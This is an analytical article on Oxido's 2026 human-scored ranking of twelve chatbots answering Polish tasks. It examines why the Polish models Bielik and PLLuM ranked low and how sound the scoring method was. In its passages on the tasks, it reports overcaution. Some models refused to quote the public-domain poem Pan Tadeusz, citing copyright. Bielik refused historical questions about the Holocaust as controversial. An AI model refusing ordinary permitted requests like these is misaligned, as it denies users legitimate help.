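# The 2026 Oxido Test of Chatbots in Polish and the Low Ranking of Polish Models

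## The report, the newspaper story and the Polish models

On 9 March 2026 the Polish company Oxido published a ranking of twelve chatbots. Eleven people scored each chatbot's answers to twenty tasks written in Polish, from quoting the national epic to drafting a sales email. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first. The two Polish entries, Bielik and PLLuM, finished tenth and eleventh, ahead only of EuroLLM, another European model. Jeleśniański (2026), who heads Oxido and wrote the report, wanted to know how well such tools serve an ordinary user who writes in Polish and expects answers in Polish.

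The daily Rzeczpospolita reported the findings on 17 March, according to XYZ's *Why Polish AI doesn't have to play catch-up*, an interview with Sebastian Kondracki, who leads the Bielik project. Media coverage focused on the two Polish models, Bielik and PLLuM, which trailed American and Chinese products in Polish even though their developers had built them specifically for that language, PLLuM with state money.

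### Models and chatbots

A large language model (or "model") is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt, which is a user's question or instruction. It builds the reply piece by piece, calculating which piece is likely to come next. Developers train it by running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters, until its predictions improve. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. A model with more parameters can store more facts and turns of phrase, but it also needs more hardware. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik 11B v3*, chose about 11 billion parameters so that the model would run on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes each, 11 billion parameters take up about 22 gigabytes. For comparison, Kondracki mentions a Llama model from the American company Meta with 400 billion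 parameters.

Bielik, PLLuM and Llama are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their parameters and run them on their own computers. A bank or a ministry can then use them without sending documents to an outside company. OpenAI and Google keep the parameters of their leading models private and sell access to the models. Openness alone did not prevent a high ranking in the Oxido test, since Llama and the Chinese model Qwen, which Jeleśniański also counts as open, took second and third place between them.

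Few people use a bare model, though. They use a chatbot, which is a web page or app built around a model, with its own instructions to the model, its own settings, a limit on how much text the model can take in, and often a web search whose results the model reads before it answers. Several chatbots can use the same model. ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 when Oxido tested them, and the scorers gave them similar but not identical marks. A good model can look poor in a chatbot with few features, and a middling one can look well informed if it can search the web.

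Jeleśniański tested the chatbots through their ordinary web pages because that is how most people use AI. He writes that this tests the tools directly and the models indirectly. The distinction is easy to miss because his report is titled an "LLM ranking" (LLM stands for large language model), and a reader who sees "Bielik 3.0" near the bottom of a chart will naturally take it as a verdict on the model.

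Jeleśniański also distinguished his test from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring that researchers use to compare models. Many require short answers that a program can mark as right or wrong. He does not dismiss benchmarks, but he thinks they are little help in judging whether a chatbot can write a difficult email. He therefore asked for open-ended answers and had people judge them.

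### Oxido and the weeks around the report

Jeleśniański writes on his blog that he has run his own company for almost fifteen years, rose from specialist to director in corporate jobs, and studied internet journalism. He now works largely as a trainer and consultant. *AI Training* lists the three courses he offers: an introduction to AI tools at work, an advanced version, and one on automating tasks. Oxido also carries out AI projects for clients.

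The test grew out of two smaller pilots, one in October 2024 and one in 2025. Bielik did well in the first. Its version 2.3 was one of three models out of nine to answer a question about VAT rates correctly, and Jeleśniański congratulated the foundation behind Bielik.

The dates for 2026 come from a summary that Jeleśniański (2026) posted on 19 March, two days after the newspaper story. He writes that he asked Bielik's representatives for an interview on 8 February and got no answer. This is his account alone, and in the same summary he mentions no such request to the makers of PLLuM. He collected the chatbots' answers on 24 February, and the report came out thirteen days later. He worked quickly because he wanted the ranking to describe the chatbots that people were using at that moment.

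Rzeczpospolita's story followed on Tuesday, 17 March, the same day Bielik's team presented its work in the United States at a conference held by the chipmaker NVIDIA. XYZ's retelling wrongly dates the report to 17 March, eight days after its release, and lists a "ChatGPT 3.1 Pro" among the tested models, evidently a mistake for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Jeleśniański says the study was "funded entirely by myself and my company" and calls it fully independent. But the web page with his summary has the heading "Exclusive sponsor", and no name or explanation appears in the text beneath it.

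Oxido's commercial interest is mostly in publicity, since a widely quoted ranking is good advertising for a firm that teaches people to use chatbots. Jeleśniański says openly that the results will go into Oxido's online courses on prompting and its projects for clients. There is much less sign that he stood to gain from any particular model winning. His company writes code with Claude, from the American company Anthropic. He prefers ChatGPT and expects to keep using it, although it did not win. Before the test, he advised clients who wanted to host a model on their own machines to consider Llama or Bielik. Afterward he added Qwen and kept Bielik.

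His work as a trainer may have shaped the test in another way. Half of the twenty tasks concern professional work, such as emails, management advice and marketing, and he calls these the most important to him for that reason. People on his courses want a chatbot for such tasks. The makers of the Polish models had somewhat different customers in mind.

### Who makes Bielik and PLLuM, and for whom

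Bielik, Polish for "white-tailed eagle", began as a volunteer effort. For *Entrepreneurial strategies for national large language models*, Sułkowski and Ulatowska (2025) interviewed four people from each of the two projects. One member of the SpeakLeash foundation told them that its community had at first meant only to gather Polish text for training a model. The collection grew to almost three terabytes. Cyfronet, the academic computing centre of the AGH University in Kraków, supplied the computing power the group lacked. Most of the money came from sponsors and crowdfunding. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) lists the current version under the Apache 2.0 licence, so companies may use and alter it free of charge.

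Kondracki describes Bielik as a compact model for businesses that handle sensitive data in Polish. He says it works best on the customer's own server, with settings chosen for the task. His main example is an application that rewrites official letters in plain language. He says the Ministry of Finance, the state social insurance institution and several banks use it. One of the developers Sułkowski and Ulatowska interviewed compared Bielik to "a more organised intern who needs to be shown how a copier works", meaning that it can do a few selected things reliably once someone has shown it how.

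Universities and state institutes developed PLLuM. Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025), in *PLLuM*, trace the idea to the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Researchers at Wrocław University of Science and Technology tested ChatGPT on 25 language-processing tasks, some in Polish, and found its Polish uneven and its knowledge of Polish culture and history shallow. The university then formed a consortium with five partners: NASK, a state research institute for computer networks; the National Information Processing Institute; two institutes of the Polish Academy of Sciences; and the University of Łódź. The first models appeared at the beginning of 2025, and the family grew to 18. The models have between 8 and 70 billion parameters, according to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025). Oxido tested one of them, PLLuM 8x7B-2025, on a website that Kocoń and colleagues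 list as a demo page.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs pays for the work and owns the results. According to Lewkowicz (2025), the funding was 14.5 million zlotys (about $3.6 million) for 2024 and 19 million zlotys for 2025. The 2025 money went to a follow-up project, HIVE AI, which the National Information Processing Institute (OPI PIB) lists at 18,983,055 zlotys. NASK leads the project, and the consortium has grown to eight institutions. The two years total 33.5 million zlotys. An expert comment in XYZ puts the cost of training one of the world's leading models at about 2 billion zlotys, some sixty times as much.

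PLLuM is meant for officials and the citizens who deal with them. Interoperable Europe's *Poland Builds Open Source AI Assistant in Mobile Citizen Application* (2025) describes a PLLuM-based assistant that was due by the end of 2025 in mObywatel, the state's app for digital documents, and was meant to explain administrative procedures in simple words. In August 2026 the ministry and NASK presented a later assistant for officials, which finds the legal basis for a decision, writes notes with sources, helps with drafting and removes personal data from documents. Rzeczpospolita's *Prawny asystent AI dla polskich urzędników* (2026) lists the prime minister's chancellery among the first offices due to get it.

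The two projects are less like rivals than they might seem from the ranking. In slides on gov.pl, the ministry mentions joint data collection with Bielik's makers and says the models complement each other. AGH University, where Cyfronet is based, is also a partner in HIVE AI.

EuroLLM, which finished last, is a European rather than a Polish model, and its developers aim to cover the languages of the whole European Union. Jeleśniański included it because companies and public bodies may want a European model to keep control of their data. It had no chatbot of its own, so he had to use it through Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models.

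There is a case for giving Bielik and PLLuM a consumer's test, although their makers argue with good reason that the main customers are organisations, and the products they point to support this. The makers have also promised more than office software. Kocoń and colleagues say PLLuM was meant to reflect Poland's linguistic and cultural richness, and half of Oxido's tasks are about Polish language, culture and facts. Sułkowski and Ulatowska describe Bielik's goal as a tool for both Polish-speaking companies and individuals. Both models also have public web pages where anyone can type in a question. A poor answer there is evidence of how that page performs, even if the model does better on a bank's server.

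### "Polish bots are idiots"

Some of the press drew a much blunter conclusion. In his summary, Jeleśniański quotes headlines such as "Polish bots are idiots". XYZ's interviewer asked Kondracki about the description "Polish bots are dimwits", which looks like another translation of the same Polish phrase. Neither Jeleśniański nor the interviewer says which outlet used it, so there are no grounds for attributing it to Rzeczpospolita.

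Jeleśniański rejected the phrase two days after the newspaper's story. He writes that his view of the results is nothing like such headlines and that he "strongly" opposes this use of his report. He argues that people should choose a model for the job it has to do, and that a model is not bad just because it is not universal. He adds that he is rooting for European models, especially the Polish ones.

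He did not take back the ranking. He writes in the report that the European models performed worst and that there is no point in pretending otherwise. But he objects to concluding from a low score that a model is stupid or its engineers incompetent. He considers the specialists capable and attributes the problem to Europe investing too little in AI and giving the companies that build it too unstable a legal framework.

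Kondracki doubted his good faith and told XYZ that the study had a clear agenda, to declare Polish AI bad. That is hard to believe of someone who had congratulated Bielik's makers in 2024, had recommended their model to paying clients and kept recommending it after the test. Kondracki's objections to the method do not depend on the motive. An unnamed commentator who defends PLLuM in the same XYZ article makes similar objections and calls the test a comparison of the incomparable.

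Kondracki was fairly relaxed about the insult itself. He recalled that a YouTube influencer had once called Bielik a stupid Polish ChatGPT, and that the remark brought in many testers whose feedback helped improve the next version. He was more worried about the people who build the model. Many of them want to work on something ambitious for the public good, and he said careless criticism saps their motivation and makes it easier for large American firms to hire them away.

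The two men also mean different things by "sovereign AI", the phrase Polish officials and developers use to promote domestic models. Jeleśniański thinks it won't exist until Europe has a model as good as the best, one that an ordinary user would pay $20 a month for. Kondracki takes it to mean working on one's own terms, by running Bielik in-house when the data are sensitive and buying from Google or Microsoft when that is cheaper. Tenth place in everyday chat is therefore bad news by Jeleśniański's standard but hardly matters by Kondracki's, as long as Bielik works well on the customer's own machines.

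## The twenty tasks and the twelve chatbots

Jeleśniański and his team wrote twenty tasks, two in each of ten categories. Half of the tasks cover Polish culture, the Polish language, facts about Poland, deductions from those facts, and Polish humour. The other half are about work. The required answers ranged from a list of companies to a radio script.

| Task | What the chatbot had to do | Judged by |
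|---|---|---|
| 1a Culture | Quote the first twelve lines of *Pan Tadeusz* | Key |
| 1b Culture | Describe Polish Christmas customs | Both |
| 2a Language | Correct a difficult text full of errors | Both |
| 2b Language | Choose the correct word in each of three pairs and say why | Key |
| 3a Facts | Give current facts about Poland; name the funniest and the wisest Pole | Both |
| 3b Facts | Say what to call the concentration camps in occupied Poland; answer three more questions about the Holocaust | Key |
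| 4a Deduction | Work out from clues where a train came from and where it was going | Key |
| 4b Deduction | Work out when an entrepreneur started a business, who was president then, and which historical event fits the story | Key |
| 5a Humour | Tell a joke that will make every Pole laugh | Taste |
| 5b Humour | Write a funny radio script about the morning commute | Taste |
| 6a Companies | List five Polish IT companies in order of founding, with dates and founders | Key |
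| 6b Companies | Set criteria for the most innovative Polish company, propose three, and label each reason as fact or opinion | Both |
| 7a Email | Write to staff about AI training, with a tactful warning that they could lose a bonus | Taste |
| 7b Email | Offer solar panels to a furniture manufacturer | Taste |
| 8a Management | Give one piece of advice to someone planning a business | Taste |
| 8b Management | Advise a manager whose employee keeps finishing work late | Taste |
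| 9a Law and tax | State the VAT rates for two situations | Key |
| 9b Law and tax | Give an opinion on a consumer-law problem | Both |
| 10a Marketing | Write a presentation on promoting and selling Kraków bagels | Taste |
| 10b Marketing | Write an advert for business travel on express trains | Taste |

Jeleśniański gave the scorers model answers for the strictly factual questions but does not say which tasks had one, so the last column classifies the tasks based on his descriptions. Seven have an answer that a scorer could check against a key, eight depend on the scorer's taste, and five involve both.

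### What the tasks test

Quoting *Pan Tadeusz* tests recall. Adam Mickiewicz published the poem in 1834, and Poles have memorised it ever since, as XYZ explains, so many of them would notice a wrong word. Unless the chatbot can fetch the text from the web, its model has to rebuild the lines piece by piece from its parameters, and one bad guess spoils the verse. Jeleśniański also set the task because he had noticed that some models refused to quote the poem on copyright grounds, although Mickiewicz died in 1855.

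The hardest pair of words in task 2b was *pomoże* and *pomorze*, which sound the same. *Pomoże* means "will help". *Pomorze* with a capital letter is the region of Pomerania, but the prompt had it in lower case as a deliberate error. Some chatbots accepted both. Jeleśniański thinks they recognised the region and overlooked the spelling. The text correction in 2a also had traps, such as Jan and Janusz, which are two different names. He admits the scorers found the results hard to assess.

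Task 3b is politically sensitive. Nazi Germany built and ran the camps in occupied Poland, and Poles object strongly when foreigners call them "Polish camps". A chatbot that repeats the phrase gets the history wrong and offends the user.

The deduction tasks require both knowledge and inference. Someone who doesn't know Polish cities can't place the train, however well they reason. Task 3a depends more on timing, because Jeleśniański wanted the facts to be as current as possible. A model has no information about events after its training text ends unless its developers have connected it to a search engine.

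An answer can take a lot of work to check even when the task has an answer key. PLLuM's list of Polish IT companies included one called Silentium, with incorrect data, probably through confusion with the brand SilentiumPC. Jeleśniański found the answer difficult to verify and thought a user could easily believe it.

Tasks that depended on taste also had conditions a scorer could check. The answer to 8a had to be one concrete piece of advice that applied before the business existed. For the bagel presentation, a chatbot had to know that the Kraków *obwarzanek* is not a pretzel and supply a campaign idea, places to sell, an outline budget and a slogan. These conditions test whether a model follows instructions rather than how good its slogan is.

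Half of the tasks about Poland have an answer key, but only two of the ten work tasks do, and six of the work tasks are almost entirely a matter of taste. A high score for work therefore mostly means that the scorers liked the answers. Many of the work tasks are also not specific to Poland. Task 8b, about an employee who misses deadlines, would pose the same problem in another country, so it tests judgement and Polish prose but hardly any knowledge of Poland.

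Only tasks 2a and 2b directly test correct Polish. In most of the tasks, a chatbot could write faultless Polish and still lose points for a missing fact, a flat joke or useless advice. Newspaper reports that a model did badly "in Polish" may therefore lead readers to imagine faulty grammar.

### Two tasks from the pilots

Jeleśniański had already used the *Pan Tadeusz* and VAT tasks in his pilots, whose results he presented at a conference. In October 2024, only Bielik 2.3, Microsoft's Copilot and o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest model for step-by-step reasoning, got the VAT question right.

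Bielik stood out in 2024 for answering the question correctly, but by 2026 most of the chatbots could, and Jeleśniański suspects that his law and tax tasks had become too easy. He reports no other result for Bielik from the 2024 pilot, and that one answer is too little to show whether Bielik has since lost ground. Gemini's progress is better documented, from outside the top three in 2024 to third in 2025 and first in 2026.

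### The twelve chatbots

Jeleśniański wanted to cover the United States, China and Europe, and to include both commercial and open models. He ended up with six American chatbots, two Chinese and four European.

| Chatbot | Model | Access | Settings and remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.2 | Paid (Business) | Automatic mode |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | GPT-5.2 | Paid (Business) | None listed |
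| Gemini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Paid (AI Pro) | Most advanced variant |
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Paid (Pro) | Extended thinking on |
| Grok | Grok 4.2 | Paid (SuperGrok) | Beta version |
| Meta AI | Llama 4 | Free | Thinking on |
| Le Chat | Mistral 3 | Paid (Pro) | None listed |
| Bielik's chat page | Bielik 3.0 | Free | None listed |
| PLLuM's demo page | PLLuM 8x7B-2025 | Free | None listed |
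| Hugging Face chat | EuroLLM 22B | Free | No chatbot of its own |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Free | None listed |
| Qwen's chat page | Qwen 3.5 Plus | Free | Automatic mode; needed a different browser |

One of his aims was to find out whether a paid subscription brings noticeably better answers, but his choice of chatbots makes that hard to tell. All six free chatbots run on models that he classes as at least relatively open, while all the paid ones except Mistral run on closed American models. A gap between the two groups could come from the subscription or from the models. To isolate the effect of the subscription, he would have had to give the same tasks to the free and paid versions of one chatbot.

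The model behind Bielik 3.0 was released in December 2025, according to the European Open Source AI Index, so it was about two months old when Jeleśniański tested it. The "8x7B" in PLLuM's name means that the model has eight sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each piece of text. An earlier 8x7B version had 13 billion active parameters, according to slides on gov.pl, which is close to Bielik's size and well below the largest PLLuM's.

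The March ranking covers only the version of Bielik before 3.1. Kondracki told XYZ that month that version 3.1 was weeks away, and *Bielik rozumie już 56 języków. Polski model AI jest teraz znacznie potężniejszy* (Malinowski, 2026) reported its release on 10 November. According to Szutiak's *Polski Bielik zna już 56 języków. To nie koniec jego możliwości*, the new version can use external tools.

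### The rule and its exceptions

Jeleśniański's rule was to use each chatbot through its standard web page, as close to its default state as possible, with the newest model available. He added no instructions of his own. He preferred automatic mode when a chatbot had one and allowed web search when it was available. For commercial products, he chose plans costing about $20 to $30 a month.

With Gemini, two parts of the rule conflicted. Google's chatbot had no automatic mode, so users had to pick a variant, and the newest version, 3.1, existed only as Pro, the most powerful one. Jeleśniański chose the newest model over something closer to a default, and he acknowledges that this gave Gemini an advantage.

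To see how much the choice mattered, he later ran more advanced variants of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through the same tasks and scored them alone. Gemini stayed first. His summary counts 320 answers because the four additional models gave twenty answers each, adding 80 to the 240 in the main test.

He also switched on "extended thinking" in Claude and "thinking" in Meta AI. These settings make a model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, which takes longer and tends to help with difficult questions. Jeleśniański does not explain why he turned the setting on in these two chatbots or say whether it was on by default in either.

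ChatGPT's automatic mode adds some uncertainty because it adjusts the amount of reasoning to each prompt, and Jeleśniański doesn't report how much went into each of ChatGPT's twenty answers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), which covers the tested model's predecessor, describes an Instant variant for everyday conversation and a Thinking variant that works longer on complex questions.

EuroLLM, which he reached through Hugging Face, was the exception to the rule about web pages.

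The list of settings has no column for web search, although much of the later dispute over the results was about it. Mistral's *Browse the web with le Chat* states that search is on by default in new conversations. Kondracki says that Bielik had no internet access, but EU Alternative's *Bielikchat* (2026), a software directory entry dated four weeks before the test, lists web search among the features of a free chatbot based on Bielik. The entry is weak evidence, and it doesn't show that Bielik searched for anything on 24 February.

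### Why he tested products

Another reason Jeleśniański tested through web pages was that a company may run its model differently there than in its API, the connection through which other programs send requests to the model. For example, OpenAI ties the amount of text ChatGPT can take in at once to the user's subscription. Testing through the API would have meant testing a version that his readers seldom use. PLLuM's makers had also encouraged people to use its chat. NASK's *Polish language model PLLuM is available*, which announced the model's release, ends with an invitation to try it.

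This is the right test for someone deciding which chatbot's web page to open, because it doesn't matter to that person whether a good answer came from the model's parameters or from a search engine.

The drawback is that nobody can trace a score to its cause. Microsoft explains that Copilot turns the user's prompt into a short search query, sends it to Bing and uses the results to improve the answer. A correct fact from Copilot may therefore come more from Bing than from GPT-5.2. A product can also lower a model's score. Asked to write the content of the bagel presentation, Claude delivered a finished presentation instead. Its scores varied widely, perhaps because some scorers liked the initiative and others wanted what the prompt had asked for.

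Jeleśniański gave every chatbot the same questions, but the models, settings and tools varied together, so separating their effects would take a different design. Only ChatGPT and Copilot shared a model, and with one answer each per task, even the small difference between those two could be chance. In a Polish pilot study on school history, Werner put the same five textbook questions to four AI configurations, including standard ChatGPT, and compared the narratives they produced. He recommends choosing the configuration to suit the use.

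Kondracki made much the same point when he told XYZ that the study had "tested the quality of the configuration". He was referring to Bielik's low score, but the objection applies equally to the high scores. Jeleśniański concluded from the strong results of Llama and Qwen that open models have nearly caught up with commercial ones. Yet he tested both on their makers' own websites, and he himself wonders what optimisations Meta and Alibaba apply there. A client who follows his advice and installs Qwen on a company server gets the model without the website, so Qwen's score is no better a guide to its performance there than Bielik's score is to Bielik's performance on a bank's server.

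### One answer each, and who may see the prompts

Each of the 12 chatbots answered each of the 20 tasks once, for a total of 240 answers. Chatbots usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a poor one the next. The clearest example is Bielik's response to the Holocaust questions in task 3b. In the test, it refused in English and called the topic controversial. When Jeleśniański repeated the task while writing his report, Bielik refused about half the time and otherwise answered correctly.

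So Bielik's mark for that task depended largely on chance. Each task makes up a twentieth of the overall average, so an answer worth eight points more would have raised Bielik's average by 0.4. Other chatbots may also have been lucky or unlucky without anyone noticing. Jeleśniański is considering three answers per task for a future edition, but each scorer already needed at least several hours to mark the 240 answers in this one.

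The report describes each task but does not include the complete set of prompts. University staff and students who want to repeat the study can get the full prompts, scoring criteria and other materials for free by writing from a university address. The commentator who defends PLLuM in XYZ complains that the test is not reproducible because the prompts are undisclosed. The complaint is fair for journalists, companies and the general public, but weaker from PLLuM's side, because researchers at the consortium's own universities could request the materials under Jeleśniański's terms.

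Without the exact wording of the prompts, an outsider can't tell whether a task was ambiguous or whether a chatbot missed a plainly stated condition. One good reason to keep prompts off the web is that developers might train their next models on them, and a later test would then partly measure memory. Jeleśniański does not give this reason, and it wouldn't explain why he shares the prompts with a student but not with a newspaper.

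## How eleven people scored the answers

Ten volunteers and Jeleśniański himself each had to score 240 answers from 1 to 10, including emails offering solar panels to a furniture manufacturer. The answers came in an Excel file under labels such as "Model 3", so that the raters would not know which chatbot had written them. One tab summed up the scores, and each of the other twenty held one task's prompt and the twelve answers to it. A separate PDF listed the criteria. The raters had about 32 hours to score all the answers and return the file.

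To get the email's score, Jeleśniański dropped the highest and lowest of its eleven marks and averaged the other nine, a method he took from ski jumping. If several raters had given the same extreme mark, he dropped only one of those marks. The chatbot's overall score was the average of its twenty task scores.

Each task had the same weight, but tasks with more varied scores had more influence on the ranking. If all twelve chatbots score about 7 on the Christmas customs task, it hardly affects the order. A task that some chatbots pass and others fail completely, such as quoting *Pan Tadeusz*, can move a chatbot several places.

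### What the trimmed mean does

A trimmed mean is an average taken after removing the extremes. Suppose eleven raters scored an answer 1, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 10. The scores add up to 74, so the plain mean is 6.73. Without the 1 and the 10, the other nine add up to 63, so the trimmed mean is 7.0.

The 1 might be a typing error, or the rater might strongly dislike sales emails. If that rater had given a 6 instead, the plain mean would have risen by 0.45, to 7.18, but the trimmed mean by only 0.11, to 7.11. Jeleśniański wanted to limit the effect of human error, and trimming does this well for a single stray score but less well for two. If the rater who gave a 5 had given a 1 instead, only one of the two 1s would have been removed, and the trimmed mean would have fallen to 6.56.

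Trimming does not correct a bias that most raters share. If all eleven had been one point too generous, with the 10 staying at 10 because the scale ends there, the trimmed mean would have been 8.0, one point too high. One such bias is a preference for longer answers, which raters showed in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) up to the point where the text began to repeat itself. A panel with that preference would reward a wordy chatbot in most of the nine marks that count.

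A rater who is harsh to all twelve chatbots does little damage, because every score falls by about the same amount, but a rater who is harsh to only one does more. Trimming works answer by answer, so it may remove that rater's mark for one task and keep it for the next. Some music competitions use a stricter rule. *Serial Position Effect in Group Decision-Making* (Bindas, Kontek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that excludes all marks from the fifth of jurors who deviate most from the average.

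### The panel

Jeleśniański invited the volunteers himself and looked for people with different jobs and different amounts of experience with chatbots. He hoped their marks would be close to those of a typical user. But people who agree to spend hours reading chatbot answers for an AI trainer are probably more interested in the subject than most, and ten volunteers are too few to show which jokes people across the country like.

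They also had to work fast. A rater who spent eight hours on the file had two minutes per answer. That is plenty of time to judge an advert, but it is tight for checking the founding dates of five companies. Raters had a model answer, but a chatbot could name companies that weren't in it. In such cases a fluent wrong answer probably got a better mark than it deserved.

Jeleśniański was both the author and a rater, which is an obvious weakness. In *LLM ranking*, Jeleśniański (2026) calls his marks blind, but he had run the chatbots himself and uses several of them for work, so he may well have recognised some answers. He also admits that his liking for OpenAI's models shows in his marks.

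Even so, his marks can't have changed the ranking much. He was one of eleven scorers, and trimming removed his marks wherever they were the most extreme. For example, he put Claude's train advert near the bottom, and it was still the panel's favourite.

He had more influence through the tasks and the criteria, which every rater used. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* compared people who had checked answers for a list of errors with people who had only judged overall quality. The first group's overall marks followed the listed errors more closely. Criteria make raters more consistent partly by leading them to value the same things, and in the Oxido test he and his team chose those things.

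The labels may also have biased the scores. Jeleśniański describes a single draw for the order of the chatbots, which suggests that "Model 3" was the same chatbot on every tab. A rater who liked Model 3's joke could then have scored its email more generously. Drawing a new order for each task would have prevented this.

### Are eleven raters enough?

It depends on how far they agree. Statisticians express the agreement between single raters as a number *r*, where 0 means that their marks have nothing in common and 1 means that they match perfectly. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives the reliability of an average over *k* raters:

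reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With eleven raters and an *r* of 0.5, the reliability is 0.92, so nearly all the variation in the averages comes from real differences between answers. With an *r* of 0.2 it is 0.73, and with 0.05 it is only 0.37. These figures ignore the trimming, which changes them slightly.

Published studies cover this range. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) advises researchers who collect ratings of words that 10 to 20 raters are usually enough, since *r* tends to be at least 0.2. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single raters reached about 0.5 when they judged models' interpretations of what people had said. But in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts who assessed chatbots' answers about financial reports barely agreed on qualities such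 as clarity. Ten linguists also barely agreed on some of the machine-written sentences in their native Kanuri, a West African language. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025) reports that, for two OpenAI models, even the average of all ten linguists' ratings had a reliability below 0.5.

Oxido's panel of eleven was larger than the panels of three to five that many studies use. Its marks were probably reliable on the VAT question and much less so on the jokes. Jeleśniański's charts show the range of marks for each answer after trimming, which gives a rough idea of where the raters disagreed. He has not published a measure of agreement, but he could calculate one from the 2,640 marks in his files.

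Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement between scorers. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, asked professional translators to score machine translations from 0 to 100. The average gap between two translators' scores for the same text fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points when they had a better tutorial and a scale that described each band of scores. Jeleśniański doesn't say whether his criteria explained the difference between, say, a 4 and a 7.

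### The missing margin of error

The ranking gives each chatbot a score to two decimal places, with no margin of error. The raters are only one source of chance variation in the scores. A different set of twenty tasks would have produced somewhat different scores, and so would a second set of answers to the same tasks.

If the gap between two chatbots varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the choice of twenty tasks gives the average gap a standard error of 1.5 / √20, or about 0.34 points, and a 95 per cent margin of about 0.7 points either way. The 1.5 is a guess, since Jeleśniański published no figure. Bielik's lead of 0.43 over PLLuM, calculated from the scores that XYZ quotes, would be well within the margin, while Gemini's lead of 1.75 over Bielik would be far outside it. On this assumption, the test can separate the top chatbots from the bottom ones, but not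 chatbots ranked next to each other.

The real margin is wider because the same eleven people marked everything. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that researchers who ignore this kind of overlap will be too sure of their results. They used 350 conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety, and made one simulated model worse than another by altering 30 per cent of its ratings at random. They then calculated the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 when they treated the ratings of each conversation as coming from separate people, and 0.045 when they took into account that the same people rated all of them.

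None of the three datasets that Pandita and colleagues used gave a significant result with fewer than 500 ratings. Oxido had 220 marks per chatbot. The comparison is loose, because safety labels differ from marks out of ten and some of Oxido's gaps were large, but it suggests caution about the small gaps. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) gives similar advice. In its large vote on speech systems in Indian languages, a stable ranking of five to seven systems took 100 to 200 raters, and even then small differences between neighbouring systems remained uncertain.

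### First and last in the file

Before the test, Jeleśniański drew lots for the order of the chatbots in the file. Qwen was listed first and Llama last, and they finished second and third in the test. He pointed this out himself, because the order in which people see things can affect how they judge them. Canic and Pachur (2014) explain in *Serial-position effects in preference construction* that people tend to prefer options they see early (the primacy effect) or late (the recency effect) to those in the middle.

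Even if order had no influence, a random draw would put two of the top three chatbots at the two ends of the order about once in 22 draws. That is rare enough to raise suspicion but far from proof.

It is also unclear which chatbots the order would have helped. In *Save the last dance for me*, Bruine de Bruin (2005) found that later performers received higher marks at the Eurovision Song Contest and in figure skating, which would mean an advantage for Llama and a disadvantage for Qwen. But in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025) found that the judges in the blind tastings of *The Great British Bake Off* favoured the first dish and gave no bonus to the last.

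In *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) suggest that judges avoid extreme marks at the start because they don't yet know how good or bad the rest will be. A good first entry therefore gets too low a mark, and a poor one too high. In two of their experiments, judges watched films of oral exams. Good exams received an A in 11.5 per cent of cases when shown fifth and never when shown first. If Qwen's answers were as good as its rank implies, being first in the file may have lowered its score.

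The effect in the Oxido test may have been small. Raters could scroll back and change a mark after reading all twelve answers, and Unkelbach and Memmert recommend judging at the end of a series to limit the effect. Bruine de Bruin, however, found the same rise in Eurovision marks whether juries voted after each song or after the whole show. The strongest evidence for a small effect comes from Zouhar and colleagues, who showed translators up to four translations side by side and found that position on the screen made very little difference to the scores. But they shuffled the order, so any remaining effect would not have fallen on the same systems each time.

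Jeleśniański hoped that trimming would reduce the order effect, but it can't do much about a bias that raters share. If nearly every rater gives the last answer an extra half point, that half point remains after he drops two marks.

Bindas and colleagues tested this kind of trimming. Students in Warsaw ranked eight landscape photographs, took a break and ranked them again in a different order. In one group of 19 the two trimmed rankings were very similar, and in another group of 19 they were only loosely related. In a group of eleven, the size of Oxido's panel, the rankings from before and after a five-week break showed no correlation, although the same photograph won both times. Bindas and colleagues attribute the differences to the order in which the students saw the photographs. However, they had no group that saw the photographs twice in the same order, so some students may have changed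 their minds. The experiment does show that dropping two marks does not guarantee a stable ranking.

A better remedy is to give each rater a different order. Jeleśniański could have shifted the list by one place for each rater, so that no chatbot came first for more than one of them. The order effects would have largely cancelled out in the average. The annotators in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) each received their texts in a new random order. One of them still noticed that a run of very subjective texts changed how the next ones looked, but no other annotator saw the texts in that order.

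The same approach would also make the scores depend less on a single answer. Jeleśniański is considering using three answers per task. If these rotated among the raters, each person would still mark 240 answers, and one unusual answer would affect only about a third of the marks for that task.

### Points and a run-off

Jeleśniański counted the results in a second way. A chatbot got two points for each task on which its average was above 8.5, one point for an average from 7 to 8.5, and none for a lower average. The maximum was 40.

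This count suits readers who want a chatbot that is often good and don't mind how badly it fails the rest of the time. It discards a lot of information because a 6.9 earns no more than a 1. Two averages of 7.0 earn two points, but a 6.9 and an 8.5 earn only one, even though the second pair has a higher mean. Qwen tied with Gemini on points, but that isn't separate evidence in Qwen's favour because both rankings use the same marks.

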